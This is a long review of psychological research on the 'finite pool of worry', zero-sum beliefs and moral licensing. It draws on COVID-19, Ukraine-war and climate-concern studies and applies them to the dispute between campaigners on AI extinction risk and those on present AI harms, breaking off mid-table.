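Weber (2006) brought the farmer study to a much wider audience in an article on why global warming did not frighten people. She described the rise in climate worry and the fall in political worry, but did not mention the number of farmers or the rise in their worry about input prices. She also cited Linville and Fischer as showing that concern about some risks falls as worry about another rises, which is a generous reading of research on the timing of good and bad events. As an example, she wrote that fear of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 seemed to have reduced Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties. She therefore advised scientists who want to alarm people about the climate to first decide which "portfolio of risks" they want the public to keep in mind.

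*There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, an article published by the think tank Climate Institute, dates the phrase to Weber's 2006 paper, but Hansen and colleagues had used it two years earlier. The article says the theory gained attention after the 2008 financial crisis. Ekinci and Van Lange cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009. Respondents could call as many problems very serious as they liked, so the fall was more than a change in how they ranked climate change against other problems.

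The finite pool offered a simple and charitable explanation, that the public still believed scientists but was preoccupied with money worries. Grist (2010), an environmental magazine, wrote that people "can only muster so much worry-energy" and cited the Argentine farmers as proof. It also reported that when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue, but that question, like Gallup's, allows only one answer. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber explained dips in climate concern in 2001 and 2008 by saying, "We only have so much attention and worry to go around". Treating attention and worry as a single quantity made the theory easier to believe, because there was already good evidence that attention is scarce.

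Ekinci and Van Lange also mention a rival explanation for the fall in American concern, which is that people take cues from politicians. Republican politicians turned more firmly against climate legislation in the same years, and voters who trusted them may have followed. If money worries reduced climate worries, concern should have fallen most among people whose finances suffered, whereas if voters followed their leaders, it should have fallen among Republicans, including those with safe jobs.

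Studies that follow the same people over time can best test whether worry is limited in total. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) reviews earlier research and finds it contradictory. Many researchers have linked economic downturns to lower concern for the climate, but those who tracked individuals, including Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, typically found no such effect. Downturns are therefore weak evidence for a finite pool of worry, though Beiser-McGrath suspected that ordinary ones were too mild to change people's priorities.

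### Worry that spreads

Affect generalization, the rival hypothesis, goes back to experiments that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983. Students read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic death and then estimated how often various misfortunes happen. Their estimates rose for all the misfortunes and, surprisingly, rose no more for those that resembled the one in the report. This suggests that the story worsened the students' mood, and that their mood then raised all their estimates. A happy story lowered the estimates.

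The experiments show that fear can spread between unrelated threats. They do not show that a long crisis makes people more afraid of everything for months, because the students judged frequencies only a few minutes after reading.

A third hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, says that more attention to one threat means less attention to others, whatever happens to worry. It is easy to confuse with the finite pool of worry. If a pandemic begins and people pay it more attention and worry about it more, the finite pool of worry predicts that they will worry less about other threats, while the finite pool of attention predicts only that they will pay less attention to them.

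| Hypothesis | Attention to climate change | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | No prediction | Falls |
| Finite pool of attention | Falls | No prediction |
| Affect generalization | No prediction | Rises |

The finite pool of attention is compatible with either of the other two hypotheses. During a pandemic, someone might read less about climate change yet fear it more, because everything now seems fragile.

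The hypothesis that worry is limited is hard to refute with mild worries, because nobody has measured how much worry a person can hold. If a new threat doesn't reduce old worries, a defender can always say that there was still room for more. COVID-19 was a good test because it is hard to imagine what would reach the limit if a deadly disease, lockdowns and a collapsing economy did not.

### The pandemic as a test

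Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019. In June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown, they repeated the questions about climate change with the 1,858 who agreed to answer again. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was had not changed significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

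When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. When asked about the future of the UK, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change, as measured by tweets, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% from March to August. The added posts about the pandemic can't account for much of this drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, and diluting the earlier tweets by that much would have lowered the climate share to about 0.143%. Part of the drop may have come from the end of an unusually busy year for climate news, with school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and wildfires in Australia.

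Evensen and colleagues began their article by stating that a finite pool of worry constrains concern about the climate, and ended it by suggesting that the hypothesis might need revision. They proposed that climate change might have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, which would protect it from the pandemic. But if the pool is finite, the pandemic would then have had to displace some other worry, and they did not look for one. Their survey also measured how serious people believed climate change to be, which is not quite the same as how uneasy they felt, since a smoker can believe that smoking causes lung cancer without worrying about it.

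*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) examined worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. It was one of the most thorough tests of the finite pool idea, and Weber, the psychologist who had done most to popularise that idea, was one of the researchers. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change did not. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry was limited.

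*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a poster on the same project, covers 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. When tweets and news about COVID-19 increased, those about climate change and terrorism decreased, while those about unemployment and the economy increased. A pandemic closes restaurants, so journalists can hardly cover it without mentioning jobs. Zhu had found much the same pattern in the news of 1990, when stories about the deficit and the war drew people's attention to the recession.

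People whose worry about COVID-19 rose also tended to worry more about the climate. Perceived similarity between the two, as global problems that scientists study, explained only part of the link. The data don't establish that "worry begets worry", as the poster puts it, because a person who loses a job in April may become more anxious about both viruses and the climate without either worry causing the other. But whatever the cause, the fact that the two worries tended to rise together is a problem for the idea of a finite pool.

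A Norwegian panel supported the hypothesis slightly more. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, used surveys of 7,998 people from January 2020, before anyone had detected the virus in Norway, and January 2021, during one of its waves. Worry about climate change fell by a small but statistically significant amount, mostly among people born before 1980. On the averages alone, it looks as though worry about COVID-19 displaced some worry about climate change.

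But Gregersen and colleagues also checked whether climate worry fell most among the people most afraid of infection, as it should have if fear of the virus had displaced it. They found that the change in a person's climate worry was unrelated to how much that person worried about catching COVID-19 or about relatives catching it. This rules out the most obvious form of displacement, but not displacement by other parts of the pandemic, such as money troubles or loneliness.

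All of these studies were observational, but Ekinci and Van Lange ran a preregistered experiment. In May 2021, they randomly assigned 402 British adults to read about either the threats of COVID-19 or the history of doors. The pandemic text made people more anxious but did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. A second experiment, on helping refugees, had the same result.

Random assignment rules out other differences between anxious and calm people as an explanation, which none of the surveys could do. But reading one more article could add only a little worry, because by May 2021 even the people who read about doors had lived through more than a year of the pandemic. Ekinci and Van Lange chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so a large one would probably have shown up. They also measured action, and worry could fall without any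 change in action. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt closer to the pandemic did somewhat more for the environment and for refugees, but this comparison was not randomised.

### War in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Europeans another sudden reason to worry. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys of about 27,000 people across the European Union from the month before the invasion and from the following autumn. Worry about climate change rose in 19 of the 27 member states and stayed the same in the other eight.

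Affect generalization would predict this increase, but the weather could also explain it. Europe had just had its hottest summer on record, with severe drought, and the war had made people think about gas. No comparable population had the heat without the war, so nobody can tell how much fear of climate change would have risen anyway. Stefkovics found slightly smaller increases in countries nearer the fighting, perhaps because people there had more to fear from it. A finite pool of worry would predict this pattern, and the war may have held climate fear back a little while the summer pushed it up. If so, the war's effect was too small to produce a net fall in climate fear, even in the countries close to the fighting.

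### Priorities and the tone of tweets

Some researchers did find that the pandemic reduced concern about the climate. Beiser-McGrath used a large British panel that had answered the same questions in November 2019 and June 2020. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (prioritise economic growth) to 10 (prioritise the environment). The average moved about a quarter of a point towards growth. The share naming the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

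Evensen and colleagues asked how serious climate change was, while Beiser-McGrath's two questions both asked people to weigh the environment against something else. This difference matters because the two articles seem to reach opposite conclusions about the same country in the same month of 2020. Beiser-McGrath's results suggest that money mattered. Among people who had not been worried about meeting their living costs, those who became very worried shifted strongly towards favouring growth over the environment. Gregersen and colleagues would have missed this kind of effect because they asked about infection.

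In *Did Increased Media Coverage of Climate Change and the COVID19 Pandemic*, Lampard, Graham and Jarvis (2024) asked three of these questions in the same surveys, which makes the difference between them unusually clear. They surveyed 6,082 British adults in four rounds during 2021. In January and February, when restrictions were tightest, only 8% named climate change and the environment as the most important issue facing the country. Later in the year, between 16% and 19% did. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the pandemic had halved concern about the climate.

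When people could choose three issues, however, the share choosing climate change stayed between 41% and 44% all year. When Lampard and colleagues asked how concerned people were about climate change, the share who were fairly or very concerned peaked at 89% in those same winter months. COVID-19 had become people's top issue, but their concern about the climate had not fallen.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, offer the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because they looked at the emotion in tweets as well as the number of them. They compared tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021 with the number of COVID-19 cases and deaths. When cases and deaths rose, people posted less about climate change, and their posts were less negative, with less fearful and angry language. If people were merely distracted, one might expect them to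 tweet less but in the same tone.

The tone could also change because different people were posting. Suppose that on a normal day, members of the public send 60 tweets about the climate, half of them fearful, while scientists and organisations send 40, of which four are fearful. Overall, 34% are fearful. During a wave of infections, the public sends only 20, half of them still fearful, while scientists and organisations tweet as before. Now 14 of the 60 tweets are fearful, or 23%. The share has fallen even though nobody has become less fearful. Only data that follow the same accounts over time could rule this out.

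Surveys and tweets have continued to give conflicting results. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, a follow-up by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Stony Brook University, describes scholars as divided over whether worry or attention is limited, with surveys appearing to favour attention. Surveys are better suited to this question because they reach people who have stopped talking about a subject. What people choose to say in tweets depends on their attention as well as their worry.

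### Predators and prey

Most of these tests pair one new threat with one old one and look for an effect in one direction. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Sotis (2023) looked for effects in both directions. She used the European Commission's regular Eurobarometer surveys from 31 countries between 2012 and 2019 to track concern about the environment, the economy, safety, social issues and immigration.

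Her method comes from ecology. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra separately worked out equations for animals that live together, such as foxes and rabbits. Without each other, the rabbits would multiply and the foxes would starve. Each encounter harms the rabbits and helps the foxes, and the number of encounters depends on how many there are of both. More rabbits therefore lead to more foxes, which then reduce the number of rabbits.

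Sotis modeled each concern as a population that can grow or shrink by itself and can also gain or lose from the presence of each of the others. The model estimates the effect of concern about the economy on concern about the environment separately from the reverse effect. If both effects are negative, the two concerns compete, as the finite pool of worry predicts. If both are positive, they feed each other, as affect generalization predicts. If one is negative and the other positive, one concern is the predator and the other the prey. An ordinary correlation can't show a predator-prey relationship because it has the same sign in both directions.

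In many countries, concern about the economy behaved like a predator and concern about the environment like its prey. When economic concern rose, environmental concern often fell afterwards, but when environmental concern rose, economic concern often rose too. Sotis proposes a "pyramid of worries", with the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top. The predator is at the bottom, unlike in a food chain, and the order is closer to the familiar idea that people see to their basic needs first.

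Eurobarometer lets people name only two problems facing their country, so some of the competition between concerns may come from the question. The surveys run about twice a year, which gives each country only about sixteen readings from which to estimate many effects. In much of Europe, economies were also recovering from the debt crisis during these years while young people began striking for the climate. The model could therefore show falling economic concern allowing environmental concern to grow, even if the two trends were separate. Still, a limit on the number of answers would tend to make every concern compete with every other, and it can't easily explain why a rise in environmental concern should increase concern about the economy.

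### What a new threat takes away

There is good evidence from surveys, newspapers and millions of tweets that a new crisis takes attention from older problems, and even researchers who disagree about its effect on worry agree on this. A crisis can also stop people from ranking an older problem as the most important. The evidence that people become less worried about the older problem is much weaker, and in several of the largest studies they became more worried. When a subject disappears from the news during a crisis, people have probably stopped thinking about it, but they usually still care about it.

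When one concern reduces another, the effect may run only one way. In Sotis's data and in the shifts that Beiser-McGrath found, concern about people's own livelihoods grew while a more remote concern shrank. If that pattern is general, a recession could reduce concern about a distant catastrophe, but warnings of such a catastrophe would do little to stop people worrying about their jobs.

That is a guess about other threats, because nearly all of these studies looked at whether worry about climate change fell as worry about something else rose. The other worry was usually about an emergency that was already killing people or costing them money. None of the studies compared a present danger with a predicted one from the same technology, as later experiments on AI have done.

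## Zero-sum beliefs

Many people expect a new worry to drive out an old one, even if it seldom does. They may be applying a more general assumption that one side's gain must be another side's loss. Psychologists have found that people often think this way about matters as different as trade, immigration, exam grades and love, and that some do so even where everyone could gain.

### What makes a situation zero-sum

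A situation is zero-sum when all the gains and losses in it add up to zero, so that the total stays constant. If two children share a cake, and their shares are x and y, then

x + y = c

where c is the size of the cake. If x grows by 50 grams, y has to shrink by 50 grams. Smithson and Shou (2016), in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, use a cake as their example of a resource that really is zero-sum. They contrast it with wealth, friendship and success, which need not be.

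A zero-sum belief is the belief that one party's gain must come at another's expense. Davidai and Tepper's (2023) review, *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, defines it as a belief held "independent of the actual distribution of resources", so it can be right or wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real trade-off, as when a minister promises that an agency will take on a new problem without neglecting its old ones, but gives it no more staff.

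In everyday speech, "zero-sum" has a looser meaning. In *Slicing the Social Pie*, a University of Chicago psychology dissertation, Wei (2022) distinguished strictly zero-sum exchanges from "hydraulic" ones, in which one person's gain means a loss for another, but not necessarily an equal loss. When different groups of people rated 30 resources by these definitions, the resources that scored high on one also scored high on the other. Someone who calls public attention zero-sum probably means only that when one problem gains attention, another loses some, which is all that displacement requires.

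Whether a zero-sum belief is right depends on what one counts. A regulator might have ten staff, seven working on biased hiring software and three on catastrophic AI risk. Until it can hire, anyone who joins one team has to leave the other, so staff are zero-sum, but the protection they provide may not be. If the seventh person on hiring software mostly rechecks colleagues' work, moving that person does little harm to the first team's work and may help the second team a great deal. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (Andrews-Fearon, Götz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tennis match, which only one player can win but which gives both players exercise.

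Suppose a bill requires companies to label deepfakes, and a legislator proposes adding a clause that requires safety tests for the most powerful AI models. A bill has no maximum length, so the new clause doesn't push out the old one. Both causes gain if the clause wins votes from people who didn't care about deepfakes. But it may also provoke so much opposition that the whole bill fails, and then both lose. Neither outcome is zero-sum, but in the second the deepfake campaigners have a real grievance, because adding someone else's concern made their bill fail.

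Suppose a citizen who has read about deepfakes gives half an hour a day to the news and spends ten minutes of it on an article about extinction from AI. That leaves her less time for other news, though not necessarily for news about deepfakes. But nobody has found a similar limit on worry, and most of the pandemic studies found little or no fall in worry about the climate. She would probably be wrong to think that the article must have made her care less about deepfakes.

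### Threat, scarcity and quick judgements

Some people see life in general as a contest, while others see a contest only in particular areas, such as trade or immigration. Davidai and Tepper think that each kind of belief can strengthen the other. The general outlook does seem to affect people's views on different subjects. A 2026 research highlight from the American Economic Association describes a survey in which people with a more zero-sum view of the world were more likely to support both redistribution and tighter immigration rules, even after the researchers controlled for party and income. Republicans who scored highest on zero-sum thinking were more favourable to redistribution than other Republicans, and the highest-scoring Democrats were more favourable to immigration controls than the rest of their party. Such people might also see causes as rivals, but the survey covered views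 on policies, not on whether concern for one problem harms another.

Davidai and Tepper trace zero-sum beliefs to feelings of threat, a sense of scarcity and a lack of deliberation. Negotiators who expect a competitive opponent are more likely to assume that the two sides' interests conflict than those who expect a friendly one. Having a personal stake has a similar effect. Feeling threatened is enough, even if the threat isn't real. A researcher who has heard the other camp call her work a distraction has reason to feel threatened, whether or not she has lost any funding.

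The effect of scarcity also depends partly on perception. Gloomy economic forecasts and comparisons with people who are better off both make people more inclined to zero-sum beliefs. Davidai (2023) found that economic inequality had this effect even when the distribution of resources was not strictly zero-sum. The AI dispute could prompt such comparisons because, according to Bristow and colleagues, critics in one camp think the other has been better at winning students and influential posts. Those posts may really be limited, but someone who has just missed one might also see other things as scarce when they are not, such as the public's willingness to care.

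Deliberation matters because the direct effects of a gain are easier to notice than the indirect ones. When somebody buys a chair, it is easier to see the money change hands than the buyer's enjoyment of the chair. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, asked people to judge whether each party to a simple exchange ended up better off. Many denied that both parties benefited, even though both had chosen to trade. People were much less likely to deny this when they were given the reasons for the exchange. Similarly, a reader can see that an article about extinction fills a page, but not how many people became curious about AI because of it and went on to read about facial recognition.

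Some evidence suggests that people are less likely to see a negotiation as zero-sum when it involves several parties than when it involves two, possibly because having several parties makes them think harder. An argument between "AI doom" and "AI ethics" has two sides, even if it could also affect other problems.

Some researchers think that zero-sum thinking evolved when people lived in small groups and competed for food, mates and status. Davidai and Tepper accept that this may explain why the tendency exists, but say it doesn't explain why it varies so much from subject to subject. They also note that people are less likely to think one side wins at the other's expense in a barter than in a purchase with money, which fits the theory poorly because barter more closely resembles ancestral trade. Much of the other evidence in this field is correlational. For example, distrust of others may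 lead people to think that life is zero-sum, or the reverse, and hard times could cause both.

### Running out of good grades

The clearest demonstration that people see limits where none exist comes from a Canadian university that forbids teachers to ration high grades, so everyone who does excellent work can get an A. Meegan (2010), in *Zero-sum bias*, told students there that 19 of the 20 students in a class had given graded presentations, showed them a chart of the 19 grades and asked what grade the last student would most likely get.

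Half of the 556 students saw a chart with mostly high grades, and the rest saw a symmetrical spread. The high grades made people more pessimistic about the last student, although they should have made people more optimistic, since a run of high grades suggests an easy marker or a strong class. The numbers below are calculated from the test statistics Meegan published.

| Predicted grade | After mostly high grades (278 students) | After a symmetrical spread (278 students) |
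|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 54 |
| B | 107 | 147 |
| C | 73 | 65 |
| D | 48 | 7 |
| F | 18 | 5 |

Predictions of a D or an F rose from 12 to 66, as if the good grades had run out. But half of the students who saw mostly high grades still predicted an A or a B. The experiment shows a tendency that affected a sizeable minority of students.

Another possible explanation is that people expect luck to even out, as gamblers do when they think black is due after a run of red. If so, a run of low grades should make people predict a high one. Meegan tested this with another 308 students, and they did not predict a high grade. If anything, they expected the last student to do badly too. People seem to think that others' successes leave less for everyone else, but not that others' failures leave more.

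In a last experiment, Meegan reminded half of 368 students that the university did not limit the number of high grades. Of the 184 who read the reminder, 14 predicted a D or an F, compared with 41 of the 184 who did not read it. The reminder was only a few sentences long, but it removed much of the effect. The students who predicted low grades may still have had good reason to. Meegan concedes that classes in which nearly everyone does very well are rare, and a student might reasonably suspect that teachers have unofficial quotas.

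If people think about problems as these students thought about grades, a surge of stories about extinction should lead some of them to assume that less concern is left for biased software, but a drop in those stories should not lead them to assume that more is left. Concern would then always seem to be running out, because people would notice the possible losses from each new problem and overlook the concern freed up when older ones fade.

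Meegan also warned that publicity about the bias could lead people to dismiss zero-sum conclusions that are correct. In his example, someone who favours a trade agreement has to show that both countries will probably benefit from it, and cannot simply point out that people underrate trade. Similarly, someone defending extinction warnings against the accusation that they take up a committee's time has to check the committee's calendar.

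### Whose gain is whose loss

In a zero-sum situation, each side's gain is the other's loss. But people often think that others gain at their expense without also thinking the reverse. *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2022) reports this pattern in seven studies of countries, negotiators, political parties and workplaces. Americans tended to think that China's gains came at the expense of the United States, but that American gains helped everyone, China included. Republicans and Democrats each thought that the other party's success helped only that party's voters, but that their own party's success helped everyone.

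The asymmetry disappeared when people judged how other parties affected one another. It grew when people felt threatened by the other side, and reassuring them about their own side's strengths eliminated it. Feeling threatened changed people's beliefs about others' gains but not about their own.

These results lead to a prediction about campaigners on AI, whom Roberts and Davidai did not study. Researchers could ask everyone the same two questions and should get roughly these answers:

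| | Does attention to catastrophe cost present harms? | Does attention to present harms cost catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners on present harms | More often yes | More often no |
| Campaigners on catastrophe | More often no | More often yes |
| People in neither camp | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

The two camps would contradict each other on both questions, so they could not both be right. But one of them could be, because an effect can run in only one direction. Sotis, for example, found that concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment, but not the reverse. A campaigner's one-sided belief therefore doesn't prove bias. Richards and colleagues made a one-sided claim of this kind and supported it with reasons about which policies prevent which harms. Anyone who disputes the claim needs to answer those reasons.

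The complaints from Whittaker and Yudkowsky are poor evidence for the prediction, even though both fit it by objecting to what the other camp takes. People have a reason to complain in public when they lose attention, but no reason to mention gaining it. The published complaints would therefore look the same if everyone privately believed that each camp takes attention from the other.

People also consistently overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) reports this finding from 12 studies with 2,615 participants. The studies suggest that people make this mistake because they see others as purely self-interested. Participants who overestimated others' zero-sum beliefs cooperated less, both in abstract games and in more everyday situations.

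Suppose a campaigner against biased software would happily share a parliamentary hearing with people who fear AI could cause human extinction. She doesn't ask them because she assumes they would treat it as a contest, and they assume the same about her. The joint hearing never takes place, though neither side saw the causes as rivals. The same error could make the belief that the causes compete look more common than it is, because each camp learns what the other thinks largely from the other camp's angriest members.

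### From rival people to rival problems

Nearly all of this research is about people, companies, political parties and countries, which can gain or lose. A problem such as climate change does not benefit when newspapers mention it, but the people involved with it can. Researchers want jobs, charities want donations and victims want to be heard. A dispute between two camps of campaigners is therefore partly a dispute between groups, and findings about groups should apply to it fairly well. It is less clear whether they apply to a newspaper reader who belongs to neither camp, because that reader has to treat the problems themselves as rivals to think that concern about extinction harms concern about bias.

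Studies of products are closer to the case of rival concerns, since product features, like concerns, are not people. Consumers tend to assume that a company that made a product greener must have taken resources away from its quality. Meegan describes a similar result for laundry detergents, where people think one sold only as a stain remover removes stains better than one that also promises to prevent fading and static. By analogy, people might trust an organisation less on biased software if it also works on extinction.

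Davidai and Tepper cite an experiment on reasoning in which people took evidence for one explanation as evidence against another, even when both could be true. People who reason this way about AI would treat a convincing report about algorithmic bias as a reason to doubt the risk of extinction, even if they had enough attention for both.

Wei studied intangible goods, such as love, respect and being heard. In one story, a girl has her mother's love, and then the family adopts another child, whom the mother also loves. Wei asked whether the girl now had less of her mother's love. Among adults, 8% gave the zero-sum answer for love and trust, 56% for popularity and leadership, and 93% for stickers and sweets. Children aged about seven to nine answered similarly.

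Whether concern for problems is zero-sum may depend on the question. People can care about a second problem without caring less about the first, much as parents can love a second child without loving the first less. But only one problem can be the top priority, just as only one person can be the most popular. If this comparison is sound, most people should accept that the public can care about both extinction and bias, and object mainly when somebody ranks one above the other. People would then see the two problems as rivals in fewer situations than the public quarrels suggest.

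Such judgements are also easy to shift. In a second study, Wei told some adults that loving takes so much energy that the mother could not create more love, and 52% of them then said that the first child had less love. Among adults who read that the mother had a big heart, 2% said so. People who hear that the public has a "finite pool of worry" get much the same hint as the first group, and that alone may lead them to start seeing concerns as rivals.

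Beliefs about recognition at work followed a similar pattern. People who read about a competitive company agreed more strongly than those who read about a collaborative one that respect for some employees meant less for others. Still, the competitive group averaged 3.8 on a seven-point scale of such beliefs, just below the midpoint. Material scarcity also had an effect. When Wei presented the company as short of resources and gave people $400 to furnish an imaginary office, they saw respect and similar goods as more zero-sum than people given $1,500 did. A tight year for research grants might likewise make researchers feel that less recognition is available.

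Two of Wei's results suggest caution. People who imagined working at the company held no stronger zero-sum beliefs than people who imagined assessing it from outside, whereas Roberts and Davidai found that having a side made a difference. This may be because Wei's questions referred to "certain employees" and "others" rather than "them" and "us". In a study of 325 business students, Wei gave some of them a brochure that stressed either competition or collaboration at their own school, and their beliefs did not differ from those of students who read no brochure. These students already knew the school, and campaigners who have spent years applying for the same grants probably resemble them more than they resemble strangers reading about an invented company.

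Unlike the other work, research on empathy measures both whether people believe it is limited and how they then respond to a second claim on their feelings. Hasson, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, led some Americans to think that empathy is limited and others that it is unlimited. All then read four accounts by Syrian refugees who had survived torture. Those who thought empathy was unlimited felt more of it, averaging 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the others. The groups already differed at the first account, before anyone could have used up much empathy, so people who believed in a limit seem to have held back from the start.

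In another of their experiments, 150 Israeli Jews read about a Jewish family and an Arab family in need.

| What people read about empathy beforehand | Empathy for the Jewish family (1–7) | Empathy for the Arab family (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| It is limited | 4.21 | 3.52 |
| Nothing | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| It is unlimited | 4.16 | 4.08 |

Telling people that empathy is unlimited raised their empathy for the Arab family without significantly lowering it for the Jewish one. If empathy were a fixed total, a gain for one family would have meant a loss for the other. People who had read nothing about empathy responded much like those who had read that it was limited, so belief in a limit may be the default. The message also affected behaviour at an arts festival in Jerusalem, where Jewish participants heard sad stories from a Jewish actor and an Arab actor. Of those who had first heard that empathy is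 unlimited, 86% chose to hug the Arab actor at the end of the meeting, compared with 70% of the others, and they were no less likely to hug the Jewish actor.

People who believe that concern is scarce may ration it, giving less to the problem that feels less like their own. A belief that problems compete for concern could therefore help to make them compete. This would link zero-sum beliefs to real displacement, but it is still an extrapolation from a few minutes of sympathy for two families described on a page to years of political support for two policy issues.

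A more direct test could use Meegan's design. Researchers could tell one group that public concern about extinction had risen sharply and another that it had stayed the same, then ask both to predict how concerned the public is about biased hiring software. Nothing in the question would limit total concern, so if the first group gave lower predictions, its members would be treating the problems themselves as rivals.

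## Moral licensing and the single-action bias

People can care about two problems and still act on only one. If people often feel that one good deed excuses them from the next, an effect called moral licensing, then acting on one problem could displace action on another even when their attention and worry haven't changed.

People who argue that causes compete often cite moral licensing. For about fifteen years it seemed to have solid experimental support, but much of that evidence has not held up.

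### Credits and credentials

Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, described two ways a good deed might free people to do something worse. In the credits account, the deed works like a deposit in a bank. A man who gave blood in the morning can snap at a waiter in the evening, knowing that it is wrong but feeling that his donation makes up for it.

In the credentials account, a good deed changes how people interpret what they do next. A manager who recently promoted a Black employee may turn down a Black applicant without suspecting herself of racism, because the promotion seems to prove she had some other reason. She doesn't feel she has used up any moral credit, because she doesn't think she did anything wrong.

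Credits should therefore run out, while credentials could excuse any number of acts, as long as each could have an innocent explanation. Credits can also offset any kind of misbehaviour. For example, Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment by Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong in which people who had chosen from a range of mostly "green" products were more likely to cheat for money afterwards. Credentials, however, should matter mainly within one subject, because a record of fairness towards Black employees is no evidence about whether somebody steals.

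The two accounts imply different rivalries between causes. If signing a letter about extinction earns credit, the signatory might use it to offset neglecting any other duty, from addressing biased software to caring for an elderly aunt. If it earns a credential, she might decide that nobody could call her careless about AI, and so see her lack of interest in biased software as a considered judgement.

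### The cement company and the police force

The modern research began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), which reported three experiments with students at Princeton University. In one, students judged whether five statements about women were right or wrong. Some students saw crude versions, such as "Most women are not really smart." Others saw the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. On average, the first group rejected 4.2 of the five statements and the second group rejected 2.5.

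The students then imagined that they managed a cement company and needed someone to negotiate with foremen and builders. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured a man. Men who had judged the crude statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the milder ones and 4.6 for men who had seen none. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups. Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women rather than made them feel virtuous.

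Just seeing sexist statements might have made men more sexist. To check, Monin and Miller had another 39 men read the statements and rate how ambiguous they were, without accepting or rejecting them. Reading the statements had no effect on the men's answers about the job.

In another experiment, 132 students picked the best of five applicants for a consulting job. The clearly strongest applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The students then considered either the cement job or a post in a police force with racist officers. Those whose strongest applicant had been the woman or the Black man showed a stronger preference for a man in the cement job or a white candidate in the police post than the other students did (4.8 versus 4.4). Even a good deed as small as choosing the best applicant seemed to be enough to produce the effect.

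The third experiment tested whether the effect depends on an audience. If people only want to look unprejudiced, the earlier choice should not help them in front of someone who doesn't know about it. But students who had a new experimenter for the second task averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 of those who kept the same one, while students with no credential averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that people were partly reassuring themselves. With only 30 students in three groups, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

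### How the effect shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect size, d, of 0.31. Researchers often use d to compare experiments that use different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At a d of 0.31, a randomly chosen person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Published studies tended to have larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the estimate may be too high.

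Suppose forty teams test an effect that doesn't exist, and two find it by luck. If journals publish only those two results, the average of the published studies will show a convincing effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this in two ways. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so the first method uses any trend toward larger effects in smaller studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. That estimate was −0.05. The second method estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, and it gave an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought that −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

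*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, a 2024 review by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, found a different fault in the earlier reviews, which had included only experiments where the researchers predicted licensing. For decades, other researchers had run similar experiments and expected the opposite. In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. For example, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The 2024 review combined 217 effects from both kinds of experiment, and their average was close to zero.

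In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) proposed that licensing depends on being watched. Once people have shown others that they are good, they can relax a little without losing their reputation. The analysis covered 115 experiments with 21,770 people.

In this table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean that one good deed led to more good behaviour. Some of the reviews used a measure nearly identical to d.

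| Review | Which experiments | Average effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* | All | 0.31 | – |
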